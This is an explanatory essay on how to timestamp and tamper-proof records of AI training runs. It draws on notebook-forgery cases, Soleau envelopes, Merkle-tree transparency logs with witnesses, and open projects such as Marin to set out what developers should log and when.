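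Wright suggested at least twice in court that any forgery of his would have been far more skilful. The judge did not believe his denials, but a careful forger with an old computer and old software probably could do better. Exposing even clumsy forgeries took a trial spread over about six weeks, and the judge said the evidence about the forgeries was more technically complex than the evidence about Bitcoin. The judge also thought the real Satoshi could easily have proved his identity, for instance by moving some of the earliest bitcoins, which requires a secret key.

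### Self-posted envelopes and Soleau envelopes

The emailed scan resembles an older practice, in which authors and songwriters post copies of their work to themselves and keep the envelopes sealed so that the postmark will show when the work existed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright in General* says that American copyright law has no provision for this "poor man's copyright" and that it is no substitute for registration. Snopes could not find a case in which an author had successfully defended a copyright this way, and doubted that courts would find the envelope reliable because the method is so easy to get around. The postmark dates only the envelope, so a person can post it unsealed and fill it later. The Copyright Alliance's *What Is a “Poor Man’s Copyright”?* allows that the postmark might have some value as evidence of a date.

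France's Soleau envelope avoids this problem. The paper version had two compartments, and the inventor put identical documents in both. The French patent office, INPI, marked the envelope with the date, returned one compartment to the inventor and kept the other sealed. If the inventor tampered with the returned copy, a court could open INPI's. The system was popular, with 36,731 deposits in 2016 according to INPI's *Chiffres-clés de la propriété industrielle* (2017). Monaco offers a similar envelope, which MCIPO's *SOLEAU guide* recommends to researchers who need to finish developing a product in secret before applying for a patent.

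INPI has accepted deposits online since December 2016. Its guide, *Déposer une enveloppe eSoleau* (2025), describes two options. The office can archive the files themselves, up to two gigabytes, or only their hashes, which the depositor's web browser computes without sending the files anywhere. A depositor who chooses hashes has to keep the files unchanged. Files that are only hashed have no formal size limit, but the guide warns that browsers may fail on files of several tens of gigabytes. A developer with a larger checkpoint could compute the hash itself and deposit a short text file containing it. Prices start at €15 for five years, and depositors can extend the storage period to a maximum of twenty years.

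The envelope is evidence that someone possessed certain information by a certain date, as Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Establish certain proof of the origin and date of the confidential information* explains, but it gives no property right. Nobody at INPI vouches for the contents, and in the hash-only version nobody there can read them. Because depositors can ask INPI to delete an envelope, someone could deposit twenty conflicting predictions, reveal the one that came true and have the others deleted. This matters a good deal for test results but hardly at all for a mathematical proof, which nobody is likely to guess by depositing variations.

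### Six ways a record can mislead

Mohsen's forgeries relied on several weaknesses at once. A bound notebook protects well against some kinds of deception and barely at all against others, so it helps to consider each weakness separately.

Backdating means writing an entry today under an earlier date. If an inventor has filled every page of a numbered book in order, there is no room to add an entry later. The forger has to make a whole new book, as Mohsen did for 1988, and get the ink and every date right. An ordinary computer file has no ink, and its owner controls the clock that dates it. Anachronisms like Wright's may still expose a forger, but a training log is mostly lines of numbers in plain text, which contain few clues to their real date.

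Binding and page numbers work best against an inventor who replaces a page, because a cut page leaves a stub or a gap in the numbering. Mohsen got around this by adding material to pages that were already signed. Notebook guides require a diagonal line through empty space to prevent this. The owner of a computer file can overwrite it and keep its name, and the new version will look as complete as the old one. Many programs save earlier versions, but whoever runs the system can usually edit or delete those too.

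A bound book does little to stop its owner from keeping a second book. The main deterrents are the labour of copying months of entries by hand and the risk of leaving traces, such as Mohsen's pen impressions. The two versions of his 1989 notebook came to light because copies of both reached the same paralegal. Copying a computer log takes seconds and leaves no marks on the original. A developer could show a regulator one version and a customer another, which computer scientists call a split view. Neither would notice unless they compared their versions.

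Some notebook owners leave out failures. Numbered pages can reveal that somebody tore out a bad result, but not that somebody never wrote it down. Notebook guides tell scientists to record every result, and a colleague at the next bench may remember any that are missing. On a computer, someone can delete even a recorded failure without leaving a gap. Repeating a test is also much easier. A developer could run the same safety test twenty times overnight, keep the best score and delete the rest, and the remaining entry would be genuine and correctly dated.

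Paper notebooks offer almost no protection against false entries written on time, since a witness's signature shows only that the page existed when it was signed, as the court held in *Hahn v. Wong*. But this kind of fraud takes foresight. Mohsen apparently learned only during the lawsuit that he needed a date in 1988, so he had to backdate. An AI developer knows from the start that it will want good safety results, so it could falsify them as it went along. It would also have less work, since a short program can generate months of plausible training measurements, while a dishonest inventor had to make up entries by hand.

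Finally, the witness may not be independent. Aly Mohsen, the inventor's brother and an Aptix shareholder, signed blank pages. The book could not prevent this, but it preserved his handwriting and ink, and it identified a person whom lawyers could question and prosecutors could charge. With ordinary computer files, the "witness" may be just another account on the company's system. An administrator who controls both the author's and the witness's accounts can write an entry and approve it without a second person seeing it.

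## How can a digital record be dated so that its owner cannot change it later?

Other people must hold some trace of a digital record from its stated date if its owner is to be unable to change that date later. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, researchers at the American telecommunications laboratory Bellcore, worked out how to arrange this around 1990, and most later systems build on their design. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, start from the laboratory notebook. They point out that its value depends on tampering leaving marks on the paper and on somebody trustworthy having seen the pages. Because a computer file has no paper to mark, they wanted to date the data itself, and to make a false date infeasible even when the dating service colludes with the forger.

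They begin with what they call a naive solution, a digital safety-deposit box. The client sends a document to a service, which records the time and keeps a copy, as the French patent office does with the files in an eSoleau envelope. But the service can read the document, has to store it however large it is, and may lose it. It is better for the client to send only the document's hash, which is 32 bytes long even if the document is a one-terabyte model checkpoint. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it as a certificate. The client can check the certificate at once, and the service doesn't have to store anything. But a dishonest service could still backdate the certificate.

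### Linking each record to the next

In Haber and Stornetta's main solution, each certificate depends on the ones before it. The service numbers the requests as they arrive. The certificate for request 500 contains that number, the time, the client's identity and the client's hash. It also contains the time, client identity and hash from request 499, and another hash that depends on request 498 and everything earlier. When request 501 arrives, the service tells client 500 who sent it.

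Suppose an AI developer is client 500 and a competitor doubts the date. The competitor can ask client 501 for its certificate, which should contain the developer's hash. It can then check more clients in either direction for as long as it likes. To backdate a document to position 500, the service would have to insert the document's hash into certificates that other clients already hold. The service also cannot postdate a document, because a certificate for a future date must contain the requests that arrive just before it, and nobody knows those yet. The service could cheat only by inventing a chain of false clients longer than any challenger would be willing to check.

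The scheme relies on clients to keep their certificates. A second version links each request to the next several requests, so a challenger needs only one of those clients to have kept its certificate. The chain also shows only that a document was stamped between its neighbours, so the dates are precise only if the service receives requests often.

Haber and Stornetta's other scheme, distributed trust, needs no central service. The client feeds the document's hash into a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short input into a long output that looks random. The output identifies *k* other clients, who each sign the hash and the current time. Because the document determines who signs, the client cannot pick a friendly witness, as Amr Mohsen did when he asked his brother to sign his notebook.

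A forger would have to keep altering the document until the list contained only accomplices. If a fraction *ε* of the clients would cheat, this takes about (1/*ε*)^*k* attempts on average. With one client in ten dishonest and twenty signatures, that is 10^20 attempts. Even with nine in ten dishonest, about 530 signatures would require more than 10^24 attempts. Haber and Stornetta add that the altered document must still look plausible. This makes a letter harder to forge but hardly protects a checkpoint, since a tiny change to a few weights gives a new hash and a model that behaves almost identically. For checkpoints, nearly all the protection would therefore have to come from the number of signatures. The leading AI companies alone are also too few to form a suitable pool.

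A linked chain gives little protection against changes by its owner if nobody else holds any part of it. *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) points out that Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, links each saved version to the previous one by hash. But a developer can change an early version and recompute the hashes from that point on. The new chain is as well formed as the old one, so nobody will notice the change unless someone else has kept a hash from the old chain to compare.

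One way to make sure of that is to print the hash in a newspaper. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) suggested daily advertisements, which libraries would keep on microfilm. In 1995 the company Surety began publishing its hashes in *The New York Times*. At regular intervals it combined all the new requests into one hash, hashed that together with the previously published value, and printed the result. According to NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future*, Haber told an audience that every bit of the printed number depended on every request since the service began.

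Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof* says customers can check a certificate against the printed number without the company's help. This matters for a record that may be needed after the firm that dated it has closed. Customers still have to trust the service not to refuse requests, as Decentralized Thoughts notes, and the newspaper to print the same number in every copy.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

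A service that dates records may receive thousands of requests a day, but an advertisement has room for only one hash. Bayer and colleagues handle this "immense flood of banal transactions" with a Merkle tree, a structure that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had used for another purpose. It combines any number of hashes into one, called the root, and lets anyone check a single entry against the root without seeing the other entries.

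Suppose a developer has saved eight checkpoints and calls their hashes A to H. It joins A and B end to end and hashes the result to get AB. It does the same with the other pairs, then pairs and hashes the results in the same way until one hash is left.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| One for each checkpoint | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H |
| One for each pair | AB, CD, EF, GH |
| One for each group of four | ABCD, EFGH |
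| Root | ABCDEFGH |

Every hash in the table is 32 bytes long, including the root. If the developer changes one weight in the third checkpoint, C changes, and so do CD, ABCD and the root.

The developer publishes the root in March. In September it wants to prove that the third checkpoint was among the eight, so it hands over the checkpoint file and three hashes: D, AB and EFGH. This short list is an inclusion proof. An outsider checks it in four steps:

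1. Hash the checkpoint file to get C.
2. Join C and D, and hash them to get CD.
3. Join AB and CD, and hash them to get ABCD.
4. Join ABCD and EFGH, hash them, and compare the result with the root published in March.

The proof must also state whether each supplied hash goes on the left or the right. If the final values match, the developer had fixed that file's content by March. The outsider learns nothing about the other seven checkpoints except some hashes.

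Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a log with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. In a simple chain, a challenger might have to follow hundreds of thousands of links to reach a value they trusted.

*RFC 9162*, a specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling for public logs of website certificates, has the log's software put a byte with the value 0 in front of each entry before hashing it, and a byte with the value 1 in front of each pair of hashes before hashing the pair. Without these bytes, someone could join A and B and pass the result off as a logged entry, since its hash, AB, is in the tree.

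Hashes can also leak information. Nobody can guess the contents of a checkpoint, but anyone could hash every possible test score from 0% to 100% and see which one matches. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes the same problem with email addresses in a public directory of encryption keys, and solves it with a kind of hash that only the directory's operator can compute. The developer can protect a test score more simply by hashing it together with a long random number, then reveal both later.

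### Proving that a log has only grown

A training log's root changes as the log grows. Someone who noted the root last month needs to know that the log still contains last month's entries in the same order. The log's operator can show this with a consistency proof.

Suppose a regulator recorded the root, ABCD, when the log had four entries. The log now has eight. The developer sends the regulator one hash, EFGH. The regulator hashes its own copy of ABCD together with EFGH and compares the result with the new root. If the developer had altered the third checkpoint in the meantime, the new tree would contain a different value in place of ABCD, and the regulator's result wouldn't match the new root.

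The check takes a little more work if the old log ended partway through a branch. If the old log had six entries, its root was the hash of ABCD and EF. The developer sends ABCD, EF and GH. The regulator first rebuilds the old root from ABCD and EF, which confirms that the developer has supplied the right hashes. It then combines EF with GH, and ABCD with the result, to get the new root. A consistency proof for a log of about a million entries needs at most 21 hashes.

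Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that protects web browsing, uses these proofs every day. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser relies on a certificate to confirm that the site's encryption key belongs to the bank. A company or charity called a certificate authority signs the certificate. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked could issue a certificate for the bank's address to a criminal. The logs do not prevent this, but they let the bank find any certificate for its address that it did not request.

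The logs also have to be cheap enough to run. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, put the yearly cloud bill for its older logs at close to seven figures, mainly because they kept their entries in databases of 7 to 10 terabytes each. Let's Encrypt has replaced them with logs that store the tree as ordinary files, each holding 256 hashes or certificates, that any web server can deliver. A training log would be far smaller. A million entries of a kilobyte each take up about a gigabyte, so the cost of storage would give an AI company little reason not to keep one.

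Another weakness of the older logs was that an operator could return a signed promise to add a certificate later, usually within 24 hours. Aas reports that operators of important logs broke this promise several times. The new logs add the certificate before responding. An AI developer should likewise treat an entry as logged only once it has an inclusion proof.

### Split views and log witnesses

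Even with these proofs, a developer can show different people different versions of its log, which is called a split view. If the developer only adds entries to each version, every inclusion and consistency proof will be valid. Laurie and colleagues admit this and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

Stronger mathematics inside the log does not stop a developer from keeping two logs and showing each to a different reader. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that nobody can feasibly find two different sequences of audit records that end in the same hash, and calls this property non-equivocation. But the developer's two logs can end in different hashes, and the readers will not notice unless they compare them.

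The usual remedy is a log witness, an independent computer that stores the latest root it has seen for each log. (The specifications call a signed root a "checkpoint", which has nothing to do with saved weights.) Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the log's operator sends the new signed root, the size of the log at the last countersignature, and a consistency proof between the two. The log witness checks the operator's signature, compares the stated size with its own records, and verifies the proof. If the log has not grown, the root must be unchanged. The log witness then saves the new root and returns a timestamped countersignature.

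An honest log witness will not countersign both versions of a split log, because the second version cannot be consistent with the root that the witness saved from the first. This takes little work, since the log witness stores only one root per log and never reads the entries. The network operator IPng reports in *Certificate Transparency* that it load-tested one of its log witnesses with 50,000 logs.

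Under *tlog-cosignature*, the specification for countersignatures, a witness's signature means only that, at the stated time, the signed root was that of the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen. The signature is even weaker evidence that an entry is true than the signatures in *Hahn v. Wong* were, but it supplies a date from a clock that the developer doesn't control.

One log witness might be dishonest or hacked, so users normally require countersignatures from several. Even a bare majority can be too few. Developers at Sigsum (2025), a project that builds such logs, discussed a rule requiring 8 countersignatures out of 15. An attacker who controls the log and one log witness can defeat this rule. The attacker shows one version of the log to seven honest log witnesses and another version to the other seven, and the corrupt log witness signs both. Each version then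 has eight valid countersignatures.

If users require *u* countersignatures out of *n*, and the people who inspect the whole log require *m*, then at least *u* + *m* − *n* log witnesses must have signed for both groups. A split view is impossible when that overlap is larger than the number of dishonest log witnesses. In the Sigsum example the overlap is 8 + 8 − 15 = 1, so one dishonest witness is enough to make a split view possible. If the inspectors required nine countersignatures, the overlap would be two, and one dishonest witness would no longer be enough.

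Valsorda's directory requires countersignatures from two of three log witnesses. One of the three belongs to his company, Geomys, which also runs the directory. If people checking the directory also accept any two countersignatures, Geomys could in principle show each of the other two witnesses a different version and countersign both, giving each version the required two. The directory is a demonstration, and nobody suggests that Geomys would do this, but an AI company that ran one of the witnesses to its own log would have the same opportunity and a stronger motive.

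This protection is easy to add. Valsorda built the whole logging system for his directory in under 500 lines of code, and getting the countersignatures takes less than a second. He found his witnesses through the Witness Network, which lists public witnesses and logs whose operators want witnesses.

The network was still young in the first half of 2026. In April, Google was running log witnesses for development and for staging, the last round of testing before full service, but was still preparing one for production. Google warns people not to rely on its development witness for any reason, and Valsorda's directory uses that witness as one of its three. In June, IPng was also still building its production log witness. A developer could have started a trial with these services, but would have been unwise to rely on them for a patent or a safety claim.

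Other projects apply the same kind of log to software more generally. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs a public log called Rekor that records signatures on released files, which need not be ordinary programs. Under SCITT, a broader standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a supplier signs a statement about a product, registers it with a log, and receives a receipt that contains an inclusion proof. An AI developer could use either to register a statement about a model, but both let the developer decide what the statement contains.

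### Timestamp services and blockchains

A developer who only wants to date a few files doesn't need to run a log. The standard commercial option is a timestamp service, much like the trusted service that Haber and Stornetta described before they added links. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, the client sends the service a hash, and the service adds the time, signs the result and returns it. Several companies that sell certificates do this for free, mostly for software publishers, while others charge a small fee. The client has to trust the service to be honest, keep accurate time and protect its secret key. Anyone who stole the key could make false stamps that look exactly like real ones.

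Blockchain anchoring relies on many competing strangers instead of one trusted company. Thousands of computers keep copies of Bitcoin's public chain of transactions. Operators called miners compete to add each new block by doing large amounts of computation, and users accept the chain that took the most computation. Decentralized Thoughts describes this as the 1991 scheme with miners replacing both the dating service and the newspaper, and notes that the original Bitcoin paper cites Haber and Stornetta.

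A developer can anchor a hash in Bitcoin by paying to include it in a transaction. To backdate the hash, a forger would have to redo the computation for the block that contains it and for every later block, faster than all the other miners combined. One transaction can carry the root of a Merkle tree with any number of entries, so a developer could anchor a whole day's log for a single fee, though Kao complains that fees on such ledgers are unpredictable. OpenTimestamps, a free public service, uses this method to pool hashes from many people. The dates are rough, because miners add a block about every ten minutes and Bitcoin's rules allow a block's timestamp to be up to two hours ahead.

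| Method | What one has to trust | Cost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp service (RFC 3161) | The service's honesty, clock and secret key | Free, or a small fee for each stamp | Seconds |
| Hash in a newspaper | The printer to use one number in every copy, and libraries to keep them | One advertisement, shared by all clients | A day or more |
| Bitcoin anchoring | That nobody can outpace the other miners and rewrite the chain | A variable fee, which many hashes can share | A few hours |
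| Witnessed log | That the overlap between groups of log witnesses includes an honest one | Running the log, since public log witnesses sign for free | Seconds, if the operator publishes that often |

The choice of method depends on who is likely to dispute the record. A timestamp service is probably good enough for two companies arguing over who had a result first, if both trust the service. But neither a timestamp from one service nor a Bitcoin transaction reveals whether the developer keeps a second set of records. A witnessed log offers more protection for a long training run, and the developer can also anchor the log's root in Bitcoin at very little extra cost.

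All these methods depend on cryptography that may weaken with age. If someone learns to make two files with the same hash, every old stamp based on that hash function becomes doubtful. Haber and Stornetta suggested renewing a certificate by stamping it again with a newer method before the old one fails. The following year, Bayer and colleagues corrected this advice. The owner has to stamp the document and the certificate together, because the certificate contains only the old hash, which a forger could by then match with a different file.

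An AI developer would therefore have to keep the original checkpoints for as long as it wanted to be able to prove their dates. Storing them could cost much more than storing the log. Timestamping also protects old signatures. If the developer timestamps a signed record today and a thief steals the developer's signing key next year, the timestamp is evidence that the signature came before the theft.

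### No later than, and no earlier than

A published hash shows that a record existed by the time the hash was published, but not how long it had existed. A developer could run a safety test in January, publish the hash of the results in March, and claim that it had just run the test on the finished model.

Bayer and colleagues explain how to show that a document was created before or after a given moment. To show that it existed before, its owner has to cause an event that depends on the document and that other people can observe, such as the publication of its hash. To show that it was created after, the owner has to include something that nobody could have predicted before then, as kidnappers do when they photograph a hostage with that day's newspaper. A public random value serves the same purpose. NIST has run a service that publishes 512 fresh random bits every minute, and the hash of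 the newest Bitcoin block would also work.

Suppose such a value appears at noon on 3 March. The developer copies it into a log entry about a safety test, adds the entry to its Merkle tree, and has log witnesses countersign the new root at one o'clock. The developer must have completed the entry between noon and one.

But this sets an earliest and latest time only for the entry. The developer could have run the test in January and pasted the random value into the entry on 3 March. Haber and Stornetta concede that if any time can pass between making a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only against backdating. The exception is a process with the stamp built into it. In their example, a telephone exchange cannot connect a call without data from the previous one, so calls cannot be backdated or forward-dated.

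A developer could date training in a similar way, by using the noon value to shuffle the data for the next stretch of training. Because the final weights depend on the order of the data, nobody could have computed the resulting checkpoint before noon. If the developer used a fresh value and published a root every hour, it could date each stretch to within about two hours. An outsider would still have to check that the developer had used the value, for instance by repeating some of the training.

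If a developer uses the random value only to pick 500 test questions from a pool of 100,000, the value doesn't prove when the answers were written. The developer could have run the whole pool in January and looked up the 500 answers in March. The value would be stronger evidence if it also controlled the random choices that a language model makes as it writes each answer, because there are far too many possibilities to prepare in advance.

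Dating records this way would rule out backdating like Mohsen's. A developer that realises in June that it needs a training run from March can write a convincing log, but it cannot get that log into a root that log witnesses countersigned in March, so the fraud would have had to start then.

### Many commitments, missing entries and punctual lies

A correct date is no help if the developer made every possible claim on that date. Suppose a company wants to appear good at forecasting which of ten open mathematical problems its next model will solve. It writes out all 2^10, or 1,024, possible forecasts, puts them into one Merkle tree and publishes the root. A year later it reveals only the forecast that came true, with a proof of ten hashes. The proof correctly shows that the company recorded this forecast a year earlier, but the forecast is worthless because the company also recorded every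 alternative.

A witnessed log makes this harder, because the signed root comes with the number of entries. An outsider who sees 1,024 entries where there should be one will ask about the rest. But an entry that is only a hash could itself be the root of a hidden tree. The log's rules must therefore specify the format of each entry in advance, for example "test 7 on checkpoint 41, third attempt", with only the confidential details hashed. Valsorda calls entry design the most important part of setting up a log like this. The rules should also specify which single log counts. Otherwise the company could spread its forecasts over several logs, or anchor them anonymously in Bitcoin.

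Even then, somebody has to read the whole log. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but Valsorda points out that it doesn't show the entry is the latest on its subject. A developer could prove that a model passed a test in March without mentioning the failure it logged in April. Valsorda and others are working on an index that would let outsiders check whether an entry is the latest without downloading the whole log.

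A logged hash also becomes useless if the developer loses the file, and nobody can tell whether a developer who reports such a loss is telling the truth. Anyone relying on the log would be wise to agree beforehand that a missing file counts against the developer.

A developer can also leave a training run out of the log. Under Certificate Transparency, browsers enforce logging. *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again* explains that a browser refuses to load a website unless its certificate carries signed receipts from enough recognised logs, so an unlogged certificate is nearly useless to its owner. AI models face no equivalent check, so an unlogged model works as well as any other and its users would see no warning.

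Finally, a developer can log a false entry that carries a correct date. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes a system that records what AI agents do and protects each record with a digital signature, an RFC 3161 timestamp and a Merkle log. In tests, it detected all three kinds of tampering he tried. But he acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and that no later check will detect it. The records were also incomplete, because the system captured every model call it was supposed to, but on average only about 65% of all the evidence it should have collected in ten test scenarios.

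Logging a record promptly works best when the owner doesn't yet know what it will later want to falsify. Haber and Stornetta give the example of a company that stamps all its documents every day. By the time it learns which ones are incriminating, it is too late to change them. A list of training data could be protected in the same way if the developer logs it before anyone complains about a particular source. This would not protect safety scores, because the developer wants good scores from the start and could falsify them before logging them.

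Certificate Transparency lets a bank catch false entries because the bank knows which certificates it ordered. Nobody outside an AI company has that kind of knowledge about its training runs. An outsider can find out whether a logged safety score is true only by testing the checkpoint or by getting evidence from someone who has tested it.

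## What should a developer write down during a training run, and when?

A developer should log each fact before knowing which version would suit it best. Before training starts, it should state the purpose of the run and the tests the model will have to pass. It should then record data and weights as the training program uses or produces them, and list failures as soon as the run ends. Most of the evidence on how this works in practice comes from open projects. In 2022 Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. A fuller and more current example is Marin, a project that began at Stanford University in 2024 and is now part of the non-profit Open Athena. Marin shares its code, data, experiments and mistakes as it works. A company that keeps its methods secret could make the same entries and publish only their hashes.

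### Before the run starts

The first entry, written before training starts, gives the run a name and a purpose. If every run in the log has an opening entry, a run without a closing entry stands out. A developer can still leave a run out of the log, but it has to decide that before it knows the result. A stated purpose also makes it harder to later describe a failed attempt at the main model as a small experiment.

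Marin goes further and publishes a forecast of its largest model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The model has 535 billion weights and began training in August 2026. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) points to a public page on GitHub, a code-sharing website, that documents the model's design, data and predicted loss. According to *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026), the team predicted the model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark, from runs 300 times smaller. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that two earlier models, with 129 billion and 67 billion weights, finished within 1% of their loss targets.

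A good forecast is some evidence that the developer did not pick the best of many runs. But Open Athena called this one a lower bound on performance, because the team meant to keep improving the model as it trained. Only a result worse than the forecast could prove it wrong. An outsider needs a list of everything the team changed afterwards to tell whether the forecast was accurate or cautious. Dial's chart of the finished run marks the main changes, including two to the data mix and two to the length of text the model trained on.

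GitHub, not Marin, sets the dates on these pages, so they are better evidence than files on Marin's own computers. But authors can edit their posts, so a countersigned hash of the page would be stronger evidence.

The developer should also log the exact version of the code. While testing the software before launch, Dial's team found a fault in one calculation that occurred about once in 10,000 steps, in about one run in ten, and made the weights in the model's last layer collapse. An outsider who knows only roughly which version a developer used cannot tell whether a fault like this affected the model.

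The developer next records the data files' hashes and the random seed, a number the program uses to derive its random choices, such as the starting weights. A developer could try hundreds of seeds and keep the one that gives the best result. To rule this out, it can log everything else first and then take the seed from a public random value released later.

The last entry before the run starts lists the planned tests and the scores needed to pass. Abramov (2026), in *AcroMELD*, did this for a small model that finds missing form fields in PDF files. Abramov set aside a collection of documents and fixed the pass mark at 0.829, the score of an earlier system. The testing program opened the collection only after checking the hashes of the finished model, its settings and its training records. Abramov then ran the test once, and the model scored 0.848. The paper also reports that the model did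 worse than a competing detector on a stricter measure.

Abramov controlled both the program and the documents, so a sceptic has only Abramov's word that nobody looked at the collection earlier. If an outside organisation had held the documents until the hashes were public, the same procedure would have been much more convincing.

### While the run is going on

Developers often change their plans during a long run. *Marin 32B Retrospective* describes how Marin trained a model with 32 billion weights in 2025. The loss kept jumping upwards, several remedies failed, and the team twice went back to an earlier checkpoint.

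| Steps | What Marin did | Part of the final model? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 80,000 | Trained the original design, with increasingly severe jumps in the loss | Yes |
| 80,000 to about 82,000 | Tried to rescue the run without changing the design | No |
| 80,000 to 160,000 | Changed the design and continued from the checkpoint at step 80,000 | Yes |
| 160,000 to 192,000, first attempt | Trained on data that included questions from a mathematics test | No |
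| 160,000 to 192,000, second attempt | Went back to step 160,000 and used different mathematics data | Yes |

The first attempt at the final stretch used 1.074 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), about a seventh of the table's total excluding the short rescue attempts. Because of that attempt, Marin had two different checkpoints for step 170,000, so a step number does not uniquely identify a checkpoint. Each entry needs the hashes of both the new weights and the checkpoint from which training continued.

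The test questions, which came from a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, had slipped in with a bundle of training data. Whether the released model learned from that bundle depends on whether the second attempt started from step 160,000 or from somewhere in the first attempt. A chain of logged hashes would let an outsider trace the released weights back to the point where the second attempt branched off.

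Marin had already changed its code to drop the file with the test questions, but its computers were still using an older saved copy of the data. A data list based on the code would have been wrong, even though everyone was honest. The training program should therefore hash the data it actually reads. Marin found the mistake only because its model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison on GSM8K when the questions came in the test's usual format. If the leak had raised the score by a few points, the team might never have looked.

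The log should also include every restart and every change of settings. Marin's run began on four groups of chips, dropped to three at step 18,500 when spare capacity ran out, and moved to a different type of chip at step 21,010. At about step 72,200, the team added a filter to limit unusually large updates, then accidentally switched it off from about step 74,000 to step 80,000, which may have made the jumps worse. People can't promptly note a change they don't know they made, so the software has to record the settings automatically. Staff are also short of time. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that one person kept this run going on most days.

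An automatic record does not explain why somebody changed a setting, so the engineer should add a sentence or two giving the reason at the time. Marin's openness also gave it outside witnesses, who watched the loss jump and sent advice. Some told the team that the run was doomed. They could confirm today that the trouble was real. They are in a similar position to the colleagues whose routine work supported Berges's notebook in the earlier case that the court contrasted with *Hahn v. Wong*.

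The order of the data affects the final weights, but the developer can log it as a short rule instead of a list of billions of items. Marin originally numbered its *N* blocks of data and, at position *x*, used block (*ax* + *b*) mod *N*, which is the remainder after dividing *ax* + *b* by *N*. If *a* and *N* have no common factor, every block comes up exactly once. With *N* = 10, *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the order is 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7, 0, 3, 6, 9. Anyone with those three numbers and the numbered blocks can work out the whole order. Marin later decided that this rule was putting similar documents too close together and replaced it with one that mixes them more thoroughly and still needs only a few short keys.

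Some uses call for more detail. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes FG-Trac, a system tried on medical data. It logs whether each person's data went into training or testing, when the program used it, and an estimate of how much it influenced particular predictions. It combines the entries in a Merkle tree and puts the root on a blockchain, so that a patient could later check what happened to their record. The log grows with every event, and the influence estimates take most of the extra computation. FG-Trac replaces each person's identifier with its plain hash, so anyone with a list of possible identifiers could hash them and look for matches.

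### When the run ends

The closing entry contains the hash of the final weights and accounts for everything that did not lead to them. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that the record should also include the rules for choosing which checkpoint to release, because a new threshold can change which model the developer releases even if the training stays the same.

Failures belong in the record because outsiders need to know how many attempts preceded a success. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) pairs a self-driving model with a public log of more than 50 experiments, including failed ones. Several entries in Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* end with the conclusion that a change brought no major improvement, and link to the discussion and measurements behind it.

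An account written after the run is a poor substitute for notes made during it. *Marin 8B Retrospective*, which covers an earlier and smaller model, warns that it was written after the run and may have minor details wrong. Readers can check the account against measurements Marin took during the run. Without such measurements, an engineer would be relying on memory, like the witnesses in the barbed wire case.

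Training usually continues after the main run, so the log has to continue until release. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Marin has extended its public records to the later training of Snowball, the model with 67 billion weights. Some of this information is on Discord, a chat service, where an outsider would have trouble finding the relevant entry. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, packages its records more neatly. It released its Olmo 3 models with the training data, code, training logs and checkpoints from every stage. Outsiders can inspect almost everything in a release like this, but they can tell only that a checkpoint existed by the release date, unless the developer published a hash of it earlier.

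| When | Entry | What it helps to support |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Name, purpose and forecast | That the developer did not pick the best of many runs |
| Before | Code version and settings | Provenance, and whether a known fault affected the model |
| Before | Hashes of the data files | That a given source was part of the planned training data |
| Before | Seed from a public random value | That the developer did not search for a lucky seed |
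| Before | Planned tests and pass marks | That the developer did not choose the tests after seeing the results |
| During | Hash of each checkpoint and of the one before it | Priority, if the model could already do something by that date, and provenance |
| During | Data the program read, and in what order | Provenance, including claims that the model never saw something |
| During | Restarts and changes, with reasons | That the log has no unexplained gaps |
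| End | Hash of the final weights | That the record belongs to this model |
| End | Failures, discarded branches and the choice of release | How many attempts preceded the success |

### Which files have to survive

The hashes in such a log take up far less space than the files they were computed from. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 800 GB. If the developer saves 1,000 checkpoints during the run, the checkpoints fill 800 TB, while their hashes, at 32 bytes each, fill 32 KB.

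The checkpoints would need more than 800 TB if anyone is to resume training from them. Abramov's checkpoints also contain the state of the random-number generators and of the optimiser, the part of the program that calculates how far to shift each weight. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight. At four bytes per average, these would add 3.2 TB to each checkpoint, so 1,000 checkpoints would take up 4,000 TB.

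A developer should keep the checkpoint files as well as the 32 KB of hashes, even though deleting the files would save money. Nobody can recover the weights from a hash, test it for dangerous behaviour or continue training from it. Without the files, 1,000 countersigned hashes show only that the developer published 1,000 numbers on certain dates, not that the checkpoints ever existed.

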